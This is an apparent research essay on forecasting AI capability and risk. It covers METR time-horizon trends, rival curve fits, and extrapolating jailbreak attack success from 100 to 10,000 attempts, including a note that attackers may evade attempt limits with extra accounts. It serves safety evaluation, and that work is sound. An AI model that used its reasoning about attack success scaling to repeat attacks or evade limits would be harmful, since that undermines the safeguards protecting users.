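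The pilot contains a hint of this, since the local exponent rose toward 1 at the larger sizes for both risks where scaling helped. The same two verdicts held in a second family, Qwen3, up to 14 billion parameters, although one depended on the smallest model. Canale used only one training method per risk and only tests with two possible answers, and he makes no claim about the most advanced assistants.

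### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The estimate takes several steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task. The geometric mean of their successful times is the task's length.
2. An AI agent attempts each task about six times.
3. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, log(p/(1 − p)) = a − b·log₂ t, where p is the chance of success on a task of length t.
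4. The horizon is the length at which p = 0.5, which is t = 2^(a/b).
5. METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line.

Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and b = 0.6. The curve then predicts success on 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour tasks. The 80% horizon would be about 48 minutes.

A model can consistently succeed on some tasks near its 50% horizon and consistently fail on others. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts at the same task therefore add less information than independent attempts would. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*,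 found that all attempts had the same outcome in 83% of the sets of repeated attempts, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

They also point out that release dates are not used to estimate the horizons. The exponential trend therefore comes from the data, not from the logistic curve.

### Exponential and rival trends

The rival formulas for the horizon h at time t differ mainly in what happens to the doubling time.

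| Shape | Formula | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | a + b·t | Gets longer |
| Power law | A·(t − t₀)^m | Grows in proportion to t − t₀ |
| Exponential | A·e^(gt) | Stays the same |
| Hyperbolic | A/(T − t) | Halves with every doubling |
| Sigmoid | H/(1 + e^(−g(t − t_m))) | Stays the same at first, then gets longer until growth stops |

Under a power law, the doubling time must get longer whatever starting date t₀ the analyst chooses. The observed doubling time has become shorter, so neither a linear nor a power-law curve fits the trend. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives a doubling time of about 210 days over the whole history, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives about 3.6 months, or 110 days, by November 2026.

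The hyperbolic curve's doubling time halves with each doubling, which is far too fast to match the data. If the latest doubling took 110 days, the one before should have taken 220 and the one before that 440. The next doublings would take 55 days, 28 days and so on, and the horizon would become infinite 110 days from now. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than either a hyperbolic or a linear trend. The later data look like an exponential that became steeper around 2024. *METR Time Horizons* describes growth rising from about 3-fold a year to about 10-fold a year.

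A sigmoid is harder to exclude, because its early part is almost identical to an exponential. METR argues against fitting one while growth shows no sign of slowing, because small differences in the data can then produce very different ceilings. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a sigmoid to METR's 15 state-of-the-art models, the latest from November 2025. The fitted inflection point, where growth begins to slow, was 6 June 2025, before the paper was published. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

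That comparison favours the sigmoid in two ways. The sigmoid has three parameters instead of two, and it was fitted on the same scale used to score both curves. Ge and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to the horizons themselves, whereas METR fitted the exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues then scored both curves on the unlogged horizons, where a few recent models with long horizons produce most of the error. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested both curves only on the data used to fit them.

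Ge and colleagues' second model multiplies two components, one for base models and one for the reasoning training that began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, each following its own sigmoid. The rationale is that a series of such technologies can look like one exponential while new ones keep arriving, but growth stops when they run out. The fit put the inflection point for base models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. The model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. They present it as a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast.

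### Checking the forecasts against later models

METR's newest estimates allow a backtest of these forecasts on models the forecasters had not seen. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) updated the time-horizon plot with a task suite that includes much longer tasks. Faisal reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about 40 hours.

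In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Weeks later, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

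The other forecasts in the table need a short calculation. The exponentials extend Opus 4.5's horizon by a year, using METR's two published doubling times. Ho and colleagues convert a capability score C into a horizon in minutes with the formula e^(3.69C − 4.58). Starting from their score of 2.65 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and adding 0.55 units a year gives about 41 hours in November 2026. The single sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point, so if it lay on the curve, the ceiling was less than twice GPT-5's horizon.

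| Forecast | Horizon in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every 196 days (trend from 2019 to 2025) | 18 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 131 days (trend since 2023) | 34 hours |
| Cotra, median | 24 hours |
| Ho and colleagues, capability trend | 41 hours (26 to 73) |
| Ge and colleagues, single sigmoid | less than 4.6 hours |
| Reported in November 2026 | about 40 hours |

The single sigmoid clearly failed. Within days of the paper's appearance, METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even its lower end was above the predicted ceiling. The two-sigmoid model has had a shorter test because its forecast diverged from the exponential only in July. A sigmoid can at most double after its inflection point, so the reasoning component had at most one doubling left after June 2026, while the reported trend doubles every 3.6 months. The evidence so far counts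 against this plateau too. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, which had not happened by November 2026.

The differences among the exponentials are less informative. An interval as wide as the one for Opus 4.6 would include both 18 and 41 hours. METR had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its old task suite, and Faisal notes that most human times in the new suite are estimates. The result does show how much the choice of period matters. In January, Cotra set her median only slightly above the long-run trend because she could not tell whether growth had really sped up, but the faster trend predicted the result better.

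The table also covers only about one year and three doublings. Ho and colleagues extend their trend to October 2028 and forecast a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They call this forecast naive because it doesn't account for what drives the trend.

### Errors in human times

METR's time horizon trend depends on how long people take to do the tasks, which is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through METR's calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 up or down. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

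The doubling time is more robust because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. At a doubling time of 110 days, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by about four months. Only an error that changes with task length affects the slope. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, so the trend from GPT-4 to a 40-hour working week covers a factor of 600. If the human times are correct for four-minute tasks but double the true value for 40-hour tasks, the true growth is a factor of 300, and the true doubling time is 12% longer. METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could cause such an error, but ErnestScribbler could not test this.

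### What a longer horizon means

A tenfold increase in the horizon does not always represent the same improvement. METR's logistic curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve, shared by all 26 models in their data, to the results on 228 tasks. The curve was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Because 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than 3-minute tasks, raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes required much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

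Nguyen and Fithian compared the methods by repeatedly fitting each one to four-fifths of the task families and predicting the results on the rest. The flexible curve scored better on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for some of these the new horizon lay outside METR's original 95% interval. They do not dispute the exponential trend, but they warn that nobody knows whether the curve stays straight for tasks longer than those in the suite, which went up to 30 hours. Another flat stretch there could make horizons rise sharply with little real improvement, while a steep stretch would make progress seem to stall.

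Lewis (2026) objects more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI has a scale on which each extra unit always means the same amount of improvement, as degrees of temperature do, so none can show that capability itself grows exponentially. The straight line in Ho and colleagues' capability scores and the exponential in METR's horizons describe many of the same models, and a simple formula converts one into the other. The objection applies to any claim that progress in general is speeding up or slowing down, but not to a forecast that a model will complete 40-hour tasks from METR's suite by a certain date.

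METR's original tasks all have answers that a program can check, so forecasts about real work must also assume that the trend holds for tasks without such answers. In the November update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task that requires judgment. Its staff found none of the results good enough to use, although Faisal reports that the best model had improved from clearly inadequate to borderline in a year.

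*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with data OpenAI and Google published on tasks from their own staff. At 80% success, the time horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam estimated METR horizons 33 and 41 times as long for the same models. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend predicts.

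Naam had no measured METR horizons for these models and inferred them from a capability index based on Ho and colleagues' method. But an error in that conversion would have to be very large to explain a factor of 33. The choice of 80% success may explain more of the gap. If more than a fifth of the tasks of a given length that staff assign are impossible as stated, no model can succeed on 80% of them, so the 80% horizon will stay below that length however capable models become.

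## When an extrapolation can support a risk decision

To rely on a fitted curve far beyond the measurements behind it, an analyst needs a mechanism that predicts the curve's form, a successful backtest over a similar extrapolation ratio, and rival formulas that agree at the target. The measurement also has to stay stable, and the prompts and attackers at the target have to resemble those in the test. Few safety forecasts meet all of these conditions. A forecast that falls short can still support a decision if every plausible value leads to the same choice.

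### The conditions and how to test them

Goodness of fit can't distinguish between formulas that diverge only beyond the data, so analysts have to choose using knowledge of the process that generated the data. For repeated attacks, the curve's shape comes from combining prompts with different success rates. This explanation predicts how many prompts have success rates near zero, which analysts can check separately from the curve, but only for success rates high enough for the test to measure.

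The mechanism also has to apply to the quantity that matters for the decision. Theorists have derived power laws for loss from correlations in the training data, even for simple models with random internal features. These derivations are a reason to extrapolate loss, but not to expect a particular dangerous ability at a particular loss.

A backtest measures a method's errors by forecasting results that are already known, and those errors include any from using the wrong formula. The backtest should extrapolate about as far as the real forecast, because errors usually grow as the extrapolation gets longer. Marin's successful forecast over a factor of 300 in compute supports another forecast over a similar factor with the same training recipe, but gives little support to one over a factor of 10,000.

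The longer the backtest, the less data is left for the fit. If the measurements span a factor of R, a backtest over a factor of F leaves a range of only R/F for fitting. With 1,000 attempts per prompt, a backtest over a factor of 100 leaves only the first ten attempts. The prompts that matter most in that range have success rates around one in ten, whereas a forecast from 100 to 10,000 attempts depends on much harder prompts. An evaluator could instead run all 10,000 attempts on an older model, but would then have to assume that the new model's hard prompts follow a similar distribution.

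A few successful backtests are weak evidence that a method is reliable. If a method passes ten independent backtests in a row, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is still 26%.

Agreement among rival formulas is the easiest condition to test in advance, because the test takes only calculation. The analyst fits every formula that the data do not exclude and compares the forecasts at the target. If all the forecasts lead to the same decision, it doesn't matter which formula is right. However, the test covers only the formulas the analyst tries, and every smooth formula would miss a sharp break well beyond the data.

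A measurement that works at small scales can fail at the target scale because a judge's rare false positives accumulate with the number of attempts. With 10,000 attempts per prompt, the judge's false-positive rate must be below about one in 200,000 per attempt for fewer than 5% of unbreakable prompts to be wrongly counted as broken.

Benchmarks can also stop distinguishing between models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, gives the example of MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43% on it in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023. Later models clustered in the high 80s, where the test could barely separate them. Evaluators can check in advance a judge's error rate and how much room a benchmark has left for higher scores, but not how developers will behave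 once a score becomes a target.

The hardest condition to test before release is that the target will involve the same kinds of queries and attackers as the evaluation. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google warns that other actors may put significantly more effort into eliciting dangerous capabilities than the company puts into assessing them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does not guarantee that the company's protections against weapons misuse will always hold, because attackers keep adapting. In a staged release, the operator can partly test the condition by comparing the first users' queries with the evaluation set before widening access. But a small group of early users will rarely send the unusual queries that cause the worst failures.

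### A worked decision

Suppose an attack has succeeded on 40% of prompts within 100 attempts, and a developer wants to know the success rate at 10,000. The anchored formula multiplies the measured failure rate of 60% by (100/10,000)^b, where b is the exponent. If the attack can never succeed on 30% of all prompts, the formula applies only to the other 30% that have resisted so far. With b = 0.3, that share shrinks to about 7.5%, and the total failure rate is about 37.5%.

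| Exponent b | Prompts that can never succeed | Forecast ASR@10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | None | 76% |
| 0.3 | None | 85% |
| 0.4 | None | 90% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 62% |

Whether this spread matters depends on the limit that the developer has set.

| Limit on ASR@10,000 | Does the model exceed it? |
|---|---|
| 30% | Yes, it already does at 100 attempts |
| 50% | Yes in all four cases |
| 70% | Yes in three cases, no if 30% of prompts are unbreakable |
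| 80% | Yes in two cases, no in the other two |
| 95% | No in all four cases |

A developer that wanted strong protection would set a limit well below 40%, and could see without a forecast that the model fails. The answer for a 50% limit is also fairly secure. The success rate would stay under 50% only if more than 47% of all prompts were unbreakable, assuming an exponent of 0.3 for the rest.

An exponent above 0.54 would reverse the answer for 95%. Schaeffer and colleagues' exponents for harmful requests reached 0.49, and Feng and colleagues fitted a value of 0.54 for one attack on a Llama model. The developer would need data from its own model to rule out exponents that high.

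The forecast doesn't settle whether the true value exceeds a limit of 70% or 80%. Testing more prompts would hardly help, because with 159 prompts the measured 40% has a standard error of about four percentage points, which moves the forecast by only one point at an exponent of 0.3. The exponent and the share of unbreakable prompts affect the forecast much more. Without any assumption about the distribution of success rates, the true value could lie anywhere from 40% to nearly 100%.

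More attempts per prompt would help show whether some prompts are unbreakable. If every prompt can be broken and the exponent is 0.3, the success rate at 1,000 attempts should be 70%. If 30% of prompts are unbreakable, it should be 55%. About 95 of the 159 prompts are still unbroken after 100 attempts, so extending the test to 1,000 attempts per prompt would take at most about 86,000 further attempts. Extending it to 10,000 could take up to 940,000.

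If the result is 70%, the remaining extrapolation is only a factor of ten, and exponents from 0.2 to 0.4 give 81% to 88%. The model would exceed both limits unless a large share of the remaining prompts is unbreakable.

Suppose instead that the result is 55%. The developer still wouldn't know whether some prompts are unbreakable or the exponent is lower than expected, but the two explanations now give similar forecasts for 10,000 attempts. If 30% of prompts are unbreakable, the forecast success rate is 62%. If none are unbreakable and the exponent is 0.125, which also fits both measurements, it is 66%. Both are below 70%, so the developer could make the decision after the longer test without knowing which explanation is right.

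The developer could also avoid extrapolating by stopping each attacker after 100 attempts. If it can do this reliably, the measured 40% is the relevant figure. The decision then depends on the limit working rather than on the shape of the curve, and attackers may get around the limit by opening more accounts or sharing what they learn.

### The probability of a very large terrorist attack

A study of terrorism shows how a forecast can be useful without identifying the right curve. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a statistical outlier. They used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007, and defined a very large attack as one that killed at least 2,749 people, the database's figure for New York. The method has four steps:

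1. Remove the New York attack from the data.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample from the remaining attacks and fit a tail model to it.
3. Calculate the probability that at least one attack in the fitted tail would be very large.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and average the results.

They reported a result for each model because they had no mechanism that predicted the form of the tail and the data could not distinguish a power law from a log-normal or a stretched exponential.

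| Tail model | Probability of at least one very large attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, x_min = 10 | 30% | 20% to 41% |
| Power law, x_min estimated | 35% | 18% to 67% |
| Stretched exponential, x_min = 10 | 19% | 12% to 27% |
| Log-normal, x_min = 10 | 11% | 6% to 17% |

The models' probability estimates differ by a factor of three, but none of them makes the event statistically unlikely. Clauset and Woodard had suggested using that term for probabilities below about 1%, and even the lowest interval is well above that. They chose not to average the models into one figure because averaging can hide uncertainty about the tail and give intervals that are too narrow.

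The extrapolation was also short, since the target was only 5.5 times as large as the largest attack left in the data, which killed about 500 people. The power law and the log-normal would have diverged further over a much longer extrapolation. A fit to data from before 1999 alone gave similar results, so the estimate did not depend on knowing what happened in 2001.

The headline range of 11% to 35% understates how much the estimates disagree. When Clauset and Woodard fitted each type of weapon separately, the overall estimate rose to 56%. For international attacks alone, which made up 12% of the data, they estimated 47.5%. The true probability for all attacks can't be lower than for a subset, so this estimate is inconsistent with the headline range, although the intervals overlap. These differences don't change the conclusion that the event was not an outlier, but they would matter to an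 insurer setting a price.

Their forecast for 2012 to 2021 required a further assumption about how many deadly attacks there would be.

| Tail model | 400 attacks a year | 2,000 a year | 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Log-normal | 4% | 19% | 64% |

Uncertainty about the number of attacks affected the forecast more than the choice of tail model did. The yearly number had risen from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and no analysis of the sizes of past attacks could predict how it would change after that. A forecast of rare AI failures has the same weakness if nobody knows how many dangerous queries users will send.

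One decade can't show which model was right. At 2,000 attacks a year, a decade without a very large attack would be only 1.5 times as probable under the log-normal as under the power law.

Other statisticians questioned the assumptions. In an *Editorial* introducing the debate, Paddock (2013) lists doubts about the quality of the data, the modelling of extreme events, and whether attacks are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. In *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the method's 90% intervals on simulated data. The intervals contained the true probability about 90% of the time in four of six set-ups, but only 64% and 71% of the time in the other two. In the 64% case, if the misses fell equally on both sides, the true probability would exceed the upper limit 18% of the time instead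 of 5%, so the limit would be a much less cautious estimate than it appeared.

### When errors have unequal costs

Underestimating a risk often costs more than overestimating it. Suppose releasing a model that exceeds a safety limit causes a loss M, and delaying a model that meets the limit causes a smaller loss D. If p is the probability that the model exceeds the limit, delay has the lower expected cost when p·M is greater than (1 − p)·D, or

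p > D/(D + M).

If M is nine times D, the developer should delay whenever p is above 10%. This threshold can settle a decision that the forecast alone leaves open. In the worked example with a limit of 80%, the model exceeds the limit if the exponent is 0.3 or more and no prompts are unbreakable. A developer who thinks there is more than a 10% chance that both conditions hold should delay, even if the lower forecasts seem more likely. A government that would act on a 10% chance of a very large terrorist attack would act under all three tail models if there were 2,000 attacks a year, but only under the power law if there were 400.

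Applying the rule requires a probability, which the spread between fitted curves does not provide. The more unequal the harms, the harder that probability is to estimate. If M is 999 times D, the threshold is 0.1%, and a backtest of a few dozen forecasts could not show whether the true probability is 0.1% or 1%. Sarma and colleagues note that, taken to extremes, an argument from unequal harms can justify almost any amount of precaution. They also list harms of acting too early that are easy to overlook, such as rules that favour large companies over small ones, limits on defensive uses of AI, and research that never takes place.

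Whether a fitting error is cautious depends on what the curve measures. A developer who ignores the floor of a loss curve will predict too much improvement and prepare for capable models too early. The same mistake on a curve of unsafe answers against the amount of safety training would make a model look safer than it will be.

One argument for using rough forecasts is that declining to forecast doesn't avoid extrapolation. A developer who tests 100 attempts and then treats 40% as the success rate has in effect assumed that every remaining prompt is unbreakable, which is the most optimistic assumption consistent with the data. Assuming that the worst query in deployment will be no worse than the worst in testing is a similar mistake. In Jones and colleagues' smaller test, even a fit through ten points did better than that assumption.

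Decision-makers may also have to act before they can be certain. Sarma and colleagues compare AI forecasts to the scenarios used by military planners, who prepare for plausible and serious events without first agreeing on their probability. For security measures, Sarma and colleagues recommend assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would be far worse than building testing capacity too early.

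The counterargument is that a decision-maker can rely on a precise number instead of better evidence. An evaluator who reports an ASR@10,000 of 84.9% tells the decision-maker nothing about the exponent or the unbreakable prompts, although changing those moves the figure by more than 20 points. False assurance is most likely when the forecast is low. The beta-binomial model missed one very hard problem in school mathematics, and a similar error in a risk forecast could lead a developer to remove a safeguard.

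Sarma and colleagues rate the continuation of scaling laws as a medium-strength signal about the future of AI. They rate specific timeline predictions as a weak signal, partly because these predictions have no track record. They recommend measures that would be useful under many forecasts, such as better evaluation and monitoring.

A rough forecast of high risk is enough to justify a small, reversible precaution, such as a longer test or a slower release, because the developer loses some time and money if the forecast is wrong. A forecast of low risk needs much more support before it can justify removing a protection, because the developer may discover the error only after the harm has occurred.

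### What safety frameworks and the EU code require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most advanced models. Signatories must define risk tiers, mostly in terms of what a model can do, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have already reached. They must justify each estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

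The code requires signatories to state the uncertainty in these timelines, but not to quantify it. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, though a single date with a written explanation could also comply. They must also estimate the probability and severity of harm using methods that are at least state of the art, but they may express the result in words, such as "unlikely" or "critical".

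Other provisions come closer to the conditions for a justified extrapolation. When a signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must include a safety margin that accounts for uncertainty in its assessments. The code gives the historical accuracy of similar assessments as an example, which a signatory could measure with backtests. The signatory must also report the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For a forecast of attack success, these could include a new method of attack or a different mix of users. These provisions do not set a maximum extrapolation ratio or require a signatory to compare rival formulas.

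Companies that signed the code have discussed combining their forecasts into one view of the industry, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. How much this would help depends on whether the companies make different mistakes. Averaging five equally accurate forecasts with independent errors would reduce the typical error by 55%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because all five companies extend the same public trend, the reduction would be only 23%.

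Google's framework relies on a forecast, although it does not explicitly require one. The company sets alert thresholds below each critical capability level to warn it when a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. How far below the critical level an alert should be depends on the rate of progress. Suppose Google measured a capability by time horizon and assessed it every six months. If the horizon doubled every 196 days, the alert would have to be at about half the critical level. If it doubled every 110 days, the alert would have to be at less than a third. Google says it may adjust the thresholds or test more often if progress makes the buffer too small. Its description of the assessment process does not require a numerical error range, and Google acknowledges that assessments often involve some subjective judgement.

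Anthropic's policy defines one of its thresholds partly by a trend. A model can cross the threshold for automated AI research if the company observes or expects progress in overall capability at twice the normal rate, and AI's own contribution to research could plausibly explain much of the increase. Anthropic defines twice the rate as two years of normal progress in one year. If effective compute normally grows 9-fold a year, doubling the rate means about 81-fold growth in a year.

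Anthropic compares the new rate with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. The threshold's definition gives no margin of error for either rate, although a slope fitted to so few models can be very uncertain. With three points, the 95% interval for the slope extends 12.7 standard errors either way. Anthropic could narrow the interval by including more models or intermediate versions. It can apply the threshold before the data are conclusive, because the doubling can be either expected or observed. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed its risk thresholds.
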